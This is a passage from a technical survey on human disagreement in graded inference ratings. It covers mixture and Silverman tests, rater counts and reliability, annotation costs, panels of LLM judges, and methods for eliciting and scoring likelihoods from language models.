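The objection that the mean may match nobody's view is decisive if the target should represent what people think. But if the target should estimate how likely the hypothesis is, the mean can still be a good estimate. Someone who hears seven forecasters call an event certain and three call it impossible, with no reason to trust one side more, could sensibly put the chance at 70%. This defence works when raters disagree about the world, but it is much weaker when they disagree about what a sentence means, because they are then answering different questions and the mean is not an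 estimate of the answer to either.

### Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's mixture test

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether disagreement about inferences is just noise around a true value. They assumed that noise would produce a single bell curve for each sentence pair, perhaps a wide one if the pair was hard. After screening, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 usable ratings each, and they tested the assumption on each pair as follows:

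1. Set aside 10 of the pair's ratings at random. This leaves between 5 and 40 ratings, 29 on average.
2. Fit one bell curve to the remaining ratings.
3. Fit a mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, to the same ratings. The fitting procedure chooses the number of curves and can settle on one.
4. Calculate how probable the 10 ratings set aside are under each model.
5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in all, and average the results.

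The model has to be tested on the ratings set aside because adding more curves can nearly always make it fit the ratings used to build it. The extra curves improve its predictions of new ratings only if other people's answers fall in the same places. Suppose half the raters cluster around −1 and half around +1 on the standardised scale, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single bell curve fitted to both clusters peaks at 0, where there are almost no ratings, and gives a new rating of +1 a probability density of 0.24, compared with 0.66 under a mixture of two curves.

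For most pairs, the mixture did no better than the single curve, but where the two differed, the mixture nearly always did better. In 20% of the pairs, its second curve had a weight above 0.2, meaning that the mixture assigned more than a fifth of the ratings to a second group. Sizable third groups were rare.

Some of the clearest splits were about language. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something is forceful by definition, and about whether "confess that" commits the writer to the truth of the confession. In an SNLI pair, they disagreed about whether two different descriptions could fit the same scene. The second cluster of ratings reappeared in data held out from fitting the model. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, so it is good evidence that much of the disagreement is not carelessness.

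The second group may not always hold a different opinion from the first. Raters who are unsure where "not entailed" belongs on the slider may put the same judgment at the far left or in the centre, and other raters given the same instructions would repeat the pattern. Holding out ratings can't rule this out, because the held-out raters used the same slider.

Ratings can also have a single peak even when the fitted model uses two bell curves. Two equally large bell curves with the same width merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Ratings often pile up near the end of a slider and trail off on one side, and two bell curves can fit that lopsided shape better than one.

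Wang, Tao and colleagues, in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023), ran nearly the same test on ratings of how similar two Chinese sentences are. On 2,000 pairs that people disagreed about, the mixture fitted better for 83% of them, but only 11.3% had a second group with a weight of at least 0.2. They still summarised every pair with a single bell curve, calling this the conservative choice. They conceded that neither a single number nor a single bell curve fits the ratings adequately when disagreement is high.

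Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 20% gives a rough idea of how much the averaging objection matters for u-SNLI. If a fifth of its items had a second group containing 20% to 50% of people, two raters picked at random for those items would come from different groups between 32% and 50% of the time. Between 6% and 10% of all the averages would mix two groups. This is a problem because Chen and colleagues published only averages, so nobody can pick out the affected items. The estimate assumes that u-SNLI, with its many neutral pairs, resembles Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sample.

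### More context, more disagreement

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagree because short sentences give them too little context. They took sentences from Wikipedia as premises and made hypotheses by swapping one word for a related one. They used 300 word pairs: 100 in which one word names a broader category than the other, 100 pairs of opposites and 100 pairs from the same category. Raters saw either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the hypothesis.

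| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from the mixture on held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph and sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

People disagreed more when they had more context. In one example, people given only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not imply the other. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal that stressed what people do on the water, one group's ratings moved towards contradiction and a smaller group's stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of single words, but that a paragraph gives them more material for drawing their own conclusions.

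They call the experiment exploratory and admit that reading effort is a confound. Paragraphs take more effort to read, and tired or inattentive raters would vary more even if they all understood the text the same way. They argue that such noise should widen the ratings without creating separate groups, so the gain from the mixture is the better measure. That gain roughly doubled from words to sentences but did not change significantly from sentences to paragraphs, so the evidence is weaker for paragraphs. The variance rose most in that last step, and effort could explain much of the rise. The experiment is still evidence against the hope that longer premises would remove the disagreement.

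### ProbCOPA's single peaks

Kamath and colleagues report a very different picture. Across all of ProbCOPA, the ratings form three peaks, for very unlikely, balanced and very likely, with a good share of ratings in between. For individual items, however, the ratings nearly always form one hump, often squeezed against one end of the scale. To check for second peaks they used a test that the statistician Bernard Silverman published in 1981:

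1. Place a small bell curve on every rating and add the curves up. With narrow curves the total has many bumps, and with wide ones it has a single peak.
2. Find the smallest width that leaves a single peak, called the critical bandwidth. Two groups that are far apart need very wide curves before they merge.
3. Draw many new samples of the same size from the resulting one-peaked curve, rescaled to match the spread of the real ratings, and find the critical bandwidth of each.
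4. Reject the hypothesis of a single peak if fewer than 5% of these samples need as much smoothing as the real ratings did.

The test did not reject the hypothesis that the ratings have a single peak for any of the 210 items. Kamath and colleagues take this to suggest that people did not interpret the items in qualitatively different ways, and that sharp splits may not arise with the right data.

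Ratings for an item can have a single peak and still be widely scattered. Ratings were tightly packed on items with a median near 0 or 100, and widely scattered on items with a median near the middle. Part of this pattern comes from the scale. If the mean rating is 95, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 22 points, compared with 50 points for a mean of 50. But everyone could have answered 50 on an item, and there was no item on which people closely agreed that the likelihood was middling. The peak in the middle of the pooled ratings must therefore come largely from people who answered about 50 on items where others answered something else.

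People also took somewhat longer on the items they disagreed about (the rank correlation between response time and spread was 0.31). Kamath and colleagues read this as a sign that the disagreement comes from difficult items rather than noise. The correlation is weak, but it fits that reading, since careless raters would have no reason to slow down on those items.

### Items, instructions or the test?

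One study thus found a second group of ratings in 20% of pairs, while the other found no pairs with a second peak. The simplest explanation is that they counted different things. A lopsided hump, or two overlapping groups, can lead the mixture test to add a second bell curve and still count as a single peak in Silverman's test.

Silverman's test also rejects too rarely. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, tried it on samples from ten single-peaked distributions. A test at the 10% level should reject about 10% of such samples, but Silverman's rejected almost none, at sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. Such a conservative test needs a very pronounced split to reject, and ProbCOPA has a median of only 28 ratings per item. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) also warns that the unadjusted test can have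 low power, meaning that it often misses real second peaks.

The ProbCOPA result itself suggests the same problem. If all 210 items had a single peak and the test had a true error rate of 5%, it should have rejected about ten of them by chance, but it rejected none. We would expect this from an overcautious test, whether or not a few items have two groups of raters.

The statisticians Peter Hall and Matthew York showed in 2001 that the resampling step in Silverman's test is faulty, and devised a correction for data confined to a known range, such as ratings from 0 to 100. *multimode* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2018) describes free software that includes this correction. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, even the corrected test usually rejected the null hypothesis too rarely when samples were small.

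The choice of items could still affect the ratings. ProbCOPA consists of short, concrete, handwritten situations, while Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew on datasets that included sentences built around verbs like "confess". Their ratings varied most on pairs from JOCI, whose hypotheses were machine-generated, though variation was broadly similar across the five datasets.

The instructions could also affect whether ratings split. ProbCOPA's practice items and verbal guide make it fairly clear where on the scale an unsupported hypothesis belongs, so they should prevent splits caused only by confusion about the scale. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's brief instructions would not prevent such splits.

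Neither study ran both tests, but both sets of ratings are public, so a partial answer would be easy to get. If the corrected Silverman test found hardly any second peaks in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings, most of the apparent conflict would come from the choice of test. If it found many, the items or instructions would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs it, the evidence does not fully support the claim that sharp splits disappear with the right data. ProbCOPA's ratings do show, without any test, that people will use the whole scale.

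### Why people disagree

Many of the clear cases come from differences in interpretation. One item in ChaosNLI has the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Those who chose entailment presumably took "can be" to imply "but aren't always", while those who chose contradiction may have read the premise as general praise.

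Other disagreements are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used four annotators, who labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotators chose all three labels in the first round, but those who had chosen entailment and contradiction rejected their own explanations in the second, which left only neutral.

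The annotators upheld 1,712 of the 1,933 explanations they had written. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it upheld their explanation.

| | Different labels, summed over 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that their own authors upheld | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that the other annotators upheld | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

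The first round produced 878 labels for 500 items, 378 more than one label per item. After the annotators checked their own work, the excess fell to 249, so mistakes explain about a third of it. This share may be too high, because annotators read their colleagues' explanations before judging their own, and some may have been persuaded to reject labels that were not mistakes. Agreement also rose partly because dropping rejected labels automatically removes disagreement. But even when the other annotators decided which labels to keep, many items still had more than one.

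Likelihood ratings need a similar check. The repeat rounds for ProbCOPA used new people, so they show that the averages are stable but not whether each person's ratings are. If the same person answers 40 one month and 70 the next, a 30-point gap between two people may not be a disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats labelling as measurement with error, uses VariErr as its case study because the second round lets researchers compare annotators with themselves as well as with each other.

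A third possible cause of disagreement is the logical form of the sentences. Words like "not", "every" and "few" change which conclusions follow. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. Readers who miss this could disagree with those who don't. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to find such words in 3,113 ChaosNLI items and compared them with how evenly each item's 100 labels were divided. The logical form of the hypothesis explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in that evenness between items. A model with 20 features of both sentences explained 5.0%.

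The kind of disagreement didn't detectably differ either. Among the items that VariErr also covers, annotators made errors and gave explanations about logical structure at about the same rates whether or not the hypothesis contained words that Choi's program counts as reversing or blocking inferences. The tourist office hypothesis contains none of these words, yet its labels are split almost evenly three ways.

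ChaosNLI took its SNLI and MNLI items from those where only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so these figures leave out the easy items that might have made logical form look more important. About one in nine of the hypotheses the program flagged contained no relevant word, and Choi shows that errors at that rate could have distorted the size of the difference between the groups. Still, an evaluator can't expect to avoid disagreement by leaving out sentences with negation.

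### Choosing the target

The choice of target depends first on what the score should measure, and then on the ratings. A mean is suitable for testing how well a model estimates the chance of something, if the raters are a sensible source of estimates. The rating distribution is better for testing how well a model predicts what people will conclude from a text, because one number can't represent people who disagree.

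| Ratings for the item | Target |
|---|---|
| Only two or three | Mean, leaving out items where the raters are far apart |
| One narrow cluster | Mean or median |
| One cluster with a long tail | Median for the typical reader's view, mean for a probability estimate |
| Two groups that read the sentence differently | Distribution, or a reworded item with new ratings |
| Two groups that use the scale differently | None until the evaluator has fixed the instructions and collected new ratings |
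| Wide spread of unknown origin | Distribution |

Wang and colleagues counted ratings as far apart when their standard deviation was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, equivalent to 10 points out of 100. In a sample of their pairs, more than 10 of 15 annotators generally agreed closely when the standard deviation was below that cut-off, and fewer than half did once it passed 0.7. They then collected 15 more ratings for each of the 6,051 pairs above the cut-off. Because the cut-off comes from trained annotators judging similarity, it is only a starting point for likelihood ratings.

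When in doubt, the distribution is the safer choice, since an evaluator can compute a mean or median from it later but can't recover the ratings from an average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also argue for it because they think whoever uses a model's output should be able to decide how to handle disputed inferences. However, careless clicks and odd uses of the scale also become part of the target, and a model gets credit for reproducing them, so the distribution's quality depends on how well the ratings were screened. Failing to find a second peak with Silverman's test is not enough reason to use the mean instead, since the test could easily miss one with 28 ratings.

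## How many people should rate each item, and at what cost

Any target an evaluator chooses would be slightly different with another group of raters. If people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of *s* points, the mean of *k* independent ratings has a standard error of *s*/√*k*. This is the typical distance between that mean and the true mean, which is the average that the whole population of raters would give and can still be wrong about the world.

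For an item with a spread of 20 points, the numbers are:

| Raters | Standard error of the mean | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | ±23 |
| 10 | 6.3 | ±12 |
| 28 | 3.8 | ±7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | ±4 |

With three raters, an item with a true mean of 60 gets an average rating below 48 or above 72 about a third of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many people. Going from 3 to 28 raters reduces the error by almost 8 points, while going from 28 to 100 reduces it by less than 2 more.

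Some items need far fewer raters than others. If an item's ratings have a standard deviation of only 5 points, three raters bring the standard error below 3 points. If raters split evenly between 0 and 100, the standard deviation is 50, and even 28 raters leave a standard error of more than 9 points.

Estimating the shape of the rating distribution takes more raters than estimating its mean. Suppose a fifth of people read a sentence differently from the rest. A sample of three raters will include nobody from that group about half the time, and a sample of ten will miss it 11% of the time. With 28 raters, there is a 94% chance of including at least three people from the group, but three is still a small number for estimating how the group rates the item.

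Votes on labels are noisy too. If 60% of people would choose one of two labels, that label will win a majority among five raters 68% of the time and among 100 raters 97% of the time. For ChaosNLI, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MNLI items that had divided the original annotators. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

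### From one rater's reliability to a crowd's

A benchmark usually reports a correlation across many items, so the important quantity is the size of the rater noise relative to the real differences between items. Suppose each rating is the item's true mean plus the rater's deviation from it. Let *T* be the variance of the true means across items and *E* the variance of the deviations.

1. Two people who rate the same items have only the true means in common, so their ratings correlate at r₁ = T/(T + E).
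2. Averaging *k* people leaves *T* unchanged and shrinks *E* to E/k.
3. Two separate averages of *k* people each therefore correlate at r_k = T/(T + E/k).
4. Multiplying the top and bottom by *k* and dividing both by T + E gives

r_k = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much lengthening a test will improve its reliability. The average correlation between two of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters, r₁, was 0.48, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for three raters (1.44/1.96) and 0.96 for 28 (13.44/13.96).

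Both figures are close to the agreement reported for other datasets. Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each pair in the u-SNLI development set, and the averages correlated at 0.70 with the original ones. The corresponding figure for ProbCOPA was 0.98. Most of the gap could come from the number of people who rated each item, rather than from ProbCOPA having much better raters or much clearer items.

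The match is only illustrative, because it applies Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 0.48, a rank correlation they calculated before removing outliers, to two other sets of items and raters. The u-SNLI pairs are mostly neutral, which may narrow the range of true means and lower the correlation, while the qualification test should raise it. ProbCOPA's 0.98 implies a correlation of about 0.63 between two individual raters, and u-SNLI's 0.70 implies 0.44 to 0.49, depending on whether the original averages had two or three ratings. ProbCOPA's individual raters therefore seem to agree more, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 0.70 and 0.98, and the ProbCOPA estimate comes from only 30 items.

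### Why a perfect model beats three people

Suppose a model outputs the true mean for every item. Its answers have variance T, the targets have variance T + E/k, and their covariance is T. Their correlation is therefore T/√(T·(T + E/k)), which equals √r_k. With three raters per item, the correlation is √0.73, or about 0.86.

An evaluator would usually compare that score with a human baseline, the score that a fresh group of people gets against the same targets. If the fresh group also has three people per item, its expected correlation is only 0.73. The model only repeats what a very large crowd would say, but it scores 0.13 above this baseline because its answers lack the noise found in averages of three people.

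The baseline also depends on how many people the evaluator puts in the fresh group. With r₁ = 0.48, the expected correlations are:

| Who answers | Against 3-rater targets | Against 28-rater targets |
|---|---|---|
| One new person | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| The average of three new people | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| The average of 28 new people | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| A model that knows the true means | 0.86 | 0.98 |

A model with a correlation of 0.75 against three-rater targets would score well above one person, slightly above the average of three people and well below the average of 28. Chen and colleagues say their baseline approximates a randomly sampled human, but it averages three people, and the table suggests that one person would score much lower. Researchers who claim human parity should report how many people their human baseline averages.

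When squared error is the measure, noise in the fresh group's ratings adds to the noise in the targets, so a model that predicted the true means exactly would have half the error of an equally large human group. Beating u-SNLI's human group on squared error, as one model already has, therefore means little by itself.

An evaluator who has the individual ratings can correct the model's correlation by estimating r₁ for the dataset, calculating √r_k, and dividing the correlation by it. A correlation of 0.60 with three-rater averages then suggests a correlation of about 0.70 with the true means. Outsiders can't make this correction for u-SNLI because only its averages are public.

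### What the existing datasets cost

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Total ratings | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u-SNLI | 61,597 | 2–3 | 123,000–185,000 | Not reported |
| ProbCOPA | 210 | 25–30 | about 5,900 | $15 an hour |
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | 500 | 50 | 25,000 | $0.30 per 20 pairs |
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 | 100 | 464,500 | up to $0.50 per ten items |

ChaosNLI's labels cost at most about $23,000 before the platform's fees. Nie and colleagues also mixed in items with known answers, about one in ten, to catch careless workers, so the total may have been somewhat higher. Collection took a month, which they attributed mostly to this screening. Two-fifths of the workers who tried the SNLI and MNLI tasks failed an entry test of five easy items.

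Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid about $375 for 25,000 ratings, or 1.5 cents each, which comes to about 2 cents for each rating that survived their screening. The ratings were cheap because the workers were paid little. They got $0.30 for 20 pairs, which is between $4 and $5.40 an hour if they worked as fast as ChaosNLI's workers, who took a median of 10 to 13 seconds per item. At ProbCOPA's $15 an hour, the same ratings would have cost between $1,050 and $1,400.

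Kamath and colleagues recruited 328 people for ProbCOPA but report only an hourly pay rate. The total was $820 if each session took ten minutes, or $1,640 if it took twenty. Each participant also spent paid time on practice items and attention checks, which raises the cost of each rating.

Most of u-SNLI's budget went on training data, which make up 55,517 of its pairs. The test set has 3,040. Collecting 28 ratings for each test pair would take about 85,000 ratings, fewer than Chen and colleagues collected in total. At ChaosNLI's rate of 5 cents per rating, they would cost about $4,300.

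Training data may not need as many raters. In *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, Kadasi and Singh (2023) drew between 1 and 100 labels per item from ChaosNLI and trained RoBERTa and other language models on each version. On the SNLI items, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 0.65 with one label per item to a peak of 0.75 with 100 when it was trained on majority labels. When it was trained on label distributions, it gained little beyond 20 labels. On another part of ChaosNLI, two weaker models did best with three. But they reduced the labels in the test data along with those in the training data. Some of RoBERTa's improvement may therefore come from a less noisy test, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra training labels helped.

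### More items or more raters

An evaluator who can afford 3,000 ratings can have three people rate each of 1,000 items or 30 people rate each of 100. Two papers favour more items, even with a single rating each, while a third favours more than ten ratings per item.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item, with as many items as the budget allows, based on a study of machine translation. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers then drew from these ratings to simulate smaller studies, with either one rating per translation or two ratings for half as many documents. For each design, they measured the chance that a repeat study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that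 differed significantly in the original. They warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, with a large enough labeling budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the more accurate of two models. Their proof covers benchmarks with two possible labels and assumes that every item has a correct label, which each annotator is more likely than not to choose. They checked smaller budgets numerically, across more than four billion combinations of settings, and found no exception.

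Suppose, for example, that one model is right 80% of the time and another 85%, that their errors are independent, and that annotators are right 80% of the time. Mistaken labels shrink the measured gap between the models from 5 points to 3. A majority of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap to about 4 points. But 1,500 labels then cover only 500 items instead of 1,500, so chance affects the result more. The better model scores higher about 98% of the time with single labels and 95% with majorities of three. More generally, using a majority of three can enlarge the measured gap by a factor of at most 1.5, while labeling three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

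The same reasoning extends to likelihood ratings if the score is squared error. If two models answer 70 and 50 and a rater answers *y*, the difference between their squared errors is (70 − y)² − (50 − y)² = 2,400 − 40y. This is linear in *y*, so the average difference over many raters equals the difference for their mean rating. A single randomly chosen rater therefore adds noise to the comparison but favours neither model. If *A* is the variance of the difference across items and *B* is the variance that one rater adds, the average over *n* items with *k* raters each has a variance of (A + B/k)/n. With a fixed total of N = nk ratings, that equals (kA + B)/N, which is smallest when *k* is 1.

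In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) aimed instead to compare models with the whole spread of human answers. They fitted a simulator to real data on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and the other from a distribution mixed with noise. They then varied the number of items and ratings to see when a statistical test could tell the two models apart. For every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the adequate design with the fewest ratings nearly always had more than ten per item. Metrics that depend on the full distribution gained the most from extra raters.

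Their design somewhat exaggerates the case for more human raters because each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are people. Raising the number of raters from 3 to 30 therefore also means sampling the model ten times as often, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. None of the datasets is about inference, but there is good reason to expect the same result there. The crowd in which 60 people rate an item 100 and 40 rate it 0 can illustrate why.

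Suppose one model reproduces that split exactly and another always answers 100. The evaluator scores both by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The expected distances are:

| Raters per item | Model that reproduces the split | Model that always answers 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 |
| 2 | 29 | 40 |
| 3 | 23 | 40 |
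| 10 | 12 | 40 |
| 28 | 7 | 40 |
| 100 | 4 | 40 |

With one rater per item, the worse model scores better, and adding items only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. In this example, two raters per item are enough to correct the ranking. Even with 28 raters, a perfect model appears to be 7 points off, so its score is hard to interpret without a human baseline.

Scoring a model by the probability it assigns to each rating would avoid this reversal. The model that always answers 100 assigns zero probability to ratings of 0, so it would score very badly even with one rater per item. But with only one rating per item, an evaluator still can't tell which items people disagree on or estimate r₁.

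| Aim | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|
| Rank models by accuracy or by squared error | More items, one rating each |
| Compare each item's rating distribution with a model's | Fewer items, more than ten raters each and preferably about 30 |
| Report a trustworthy value for a particular item | As many raters as the standard error requires |
| Estimate the ceiling or a human baseline | Several raters on at least a random subset of items |

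These recommendations treat items as free, which is reasonable for image captions but not for handwritten situations like ProbCOPA's. Dorner and Hardt list expensive items among the exceptions to their result. If an item costs *c* to write and check and a rating costs *w*, the most precise squared-error comparison for a given budget comes from √(Bc/(Aw)) raters per item. If *A* and *B* are equal and each rating costs 5 cents, that is about six raters for a $2 item and about 14 for a $10 item.

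### Sending raters where people disagree

An evaluator can save money by using fewer raters for items on which people agree closely. Suppose half the items have a spread of 10 points and half a spread of 30, and the budget allows an average of 20 raters per item. The most efficient division is proportional to the spread, with 10 raters for each low-spread item and 30 for each high-spread item. This lowers the average squared standard error to 20, from 25 when every item gets 20 raters. An evaluator who used the same number of raters for every item would need 25 per item to get the same error, so the proportional division saves a fifth of the ratings.

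The evaluator has to know in advance which items will divide people. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried to predict this from the text alone for graded ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The correlation between their predictions and the observed variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the dataset and method. They suggest giving more annotators to controversial items but did not test how much money this would save. With correlations this low, the saving would probably be well under a fifth.

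The predictions may be better than these correlations suggest. Most items in two of the three datasets had only about four or five ratings, so the observed variances were very noisy, which limits how well any prediction can correlate with them. But Zhang and Çöltekin's models tended to underestimate disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, which are the ones an evaluator would most want to identify.

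A safer approach is to collect a few ratings for every item, then add more for items whose ratings are far apart. This can still miss a minority reading. If 20% of people read an item differently, there is a 33% chance that the first five raters include none of them, and the item may then look settled. Collecting extra ratings for a random sample of the items that look settled would show how often this happens.

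### Panels of models as raters

Language models can label thousands of items cheaply, so researchers may want to use a panel of them in place of people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the share of 32 models choosing each label for a ChaosNLI item with the share of people choosing it. They then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels per item would give the same average squared error as the panel.

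If people's labels for an item divide 60%, 30% and 10%, one human label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Averaging *m* labels reduces this to 0.54/*m*, so a panel of models with an error of 0.18 is as accurate as three people. Across ChaosNLI's three tasks, the 32 models matched the accuracy of 2.3 to 3.75 people.

Adding more models would hardly help. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 2.4 to 4 people, because the models make many of the same mistakes and averaging removes only the mistakes they don't share. The estimate rises to 4.2 to 6.5 people if the panel is matched to people by how varied its errors are instead of how large they are. But varied errors are of little use if the panel's average is still far from people's answers, so an evaluator who needs a target should use the lower figures.

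A small panel chosen partly for varied mistakes can do better than one made up of the most accurate models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with weaker ones that made different mistakes. The panel's errors became 25% to 56% more varied, by the same measure in human equivalents, and its majority vote became slightly more accurate.

At ChaosNLI's rate of pay, 3.75 human labels cost less than 20 cents, so a panel of models saves at most about $570 on a test set the size of u-SNLI's. A target made by models is also risky for evaluating other models, because a new model that shares the panel's mistakes will score well for repeating them, and human ratings would be needed to detect this. Li and colleagues studied only categorical labels, so a panel that gives likelihood ratings could be worth more or less.

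## Obtaining likelihoods from a model and scoring them

There are several ways to get a likelihood from a language model, and they can give different answers for the same model and item.

| Method | What the number is | Works for closed reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | How a trained classifier divides its probability among the labels | No |
| "True"/"false" probabilities | How likely the model is to write "true" rather than "false" | Usually not |
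| Verbalized likelihood | The number the model writes in its answer | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | The spread of the model's answers over many runs | Yes |
| Expected value over bins | A weighted average over intervals of the scale, from a fine-tuned model | Usually not |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and a closed model is available only through its provider's interface. Kamath and colleagues note that users of most leading reasoning models cannot access token probabilities, the probabilities a model computes for each possible next word or piece of a word. Access would only partly solve the problem, because the reasoning determines the final answer, and the probabilities right after the question may therefore differ from those after several paragraphs of reasoning.

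### Class probabilities and the words "true" and "false"

A classifier trained on inference labels produces a probability for each label. Nie and colleagues compared these probabilities with the shares of their 100 annotators who chose each label. Both sets add up to 1, so they are easy to compare. But the training data gave each item a single correct label, and nothing in the training makes an output of 0.6 mean that 60% of people would choose that label.

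Turning class probabilities into a likelihood requires a value on the scale for each label. To train a model on SNLI's labels, Chen and colleagues used the average u-SNLI rating for each: 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, used 1, 0.2 and 0 to convert ChaosNLI's votes. If a classifier gives 0.3 to entailment, 0.6 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction, the likelihood is 54% with the u-SNLI values and 42% with the other set. An evaluator with enough ratings to train on can avoid this choice. Chen and colleagues replaced the classifier's three outputs with one number between 0 and 1 and trained the model to match the average human ratings.

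A general-purpose language model needs no such training. The evaluator can ask whether the hypothesis is true and compare the probabilities of the two answers:

likelihood = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false"))

The division hides how much probability goes to other words. If "true" has a probability of 0.30, "false" has 0.10, and the other 0.60 goes to openings such as "It" or "Well", the formula still gives 0.75. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) had a related problem. They estimated label probabilities for inference items from only the five most probable tokens, so they could not tell how much of the remaining probability belonged to each label.

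The formula and a slider also measure slightly different things. Someone who thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely should answer "true" every time if the only options are "true" and "false", and a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.99 may be doing the same. Token probabilities can be wrong even when the prompt contains the right number. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probability for the heads token was far from the stated bias. The model did much better when it stated the probabilities in words or wrote out 30 flips in a row. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to flatten overconfident probabilities, reduced the mismatch.

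### Numbers that a model writes

An evaluator can obtain a verbalized likelihood by asking the model for one. Kamath and colleagues gave each model a situation and a possible effect, asked how likely the effect was from 0 to 100, and included the verbal guide that people had seen under the slider. This method works with any model that follows instructions, and it asks nearly the same question that people answered.

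Models asked for a number tend to give one of a few round ones. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. These ratings measure confidence in the model's own answer, which is different from the likelihood of a hypothesis. The models were usually right, which partly justifies the high values but doesn't explain the rounding. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the responses, though they were only 7 of the 36 options.

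People also round their ratings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that speakers use multiples of five as approximations, so a rater who answers 65 may just mean "somewhere in the sixties". Such rounding is harmless, but a model that uses only four or five values gives the same number to items that people clearly distinguish. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that stated confidences rank cases surprisingly well but are too coarse for precise cut-offs. For example, there may be no threshold that selects the most confident 70% of cases.

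Where token probabilities are available, they can restore some of the detail that the written number leaves out. A model that writes 70 may have been almost as likely to write 80. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tens and units digits instead of the written number. This raised the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 to at least 630.

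Another approach is to ask a model for several weighted estimates in one answer and average them. Jhang (2026) tried this in *Hearsay or Fact?* with 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on premise–hypothesis pairs from an extension of SNLI. The share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But those pairs have no known probabilities, so the less extreme answers were not necessarily better.

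Asking a model to weight its own probability estimates may make the result less accurate. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using tasks in which Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability. Asking for weights along with the estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Ignoring the weights when averaging the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for weights rather than from using them in the average.

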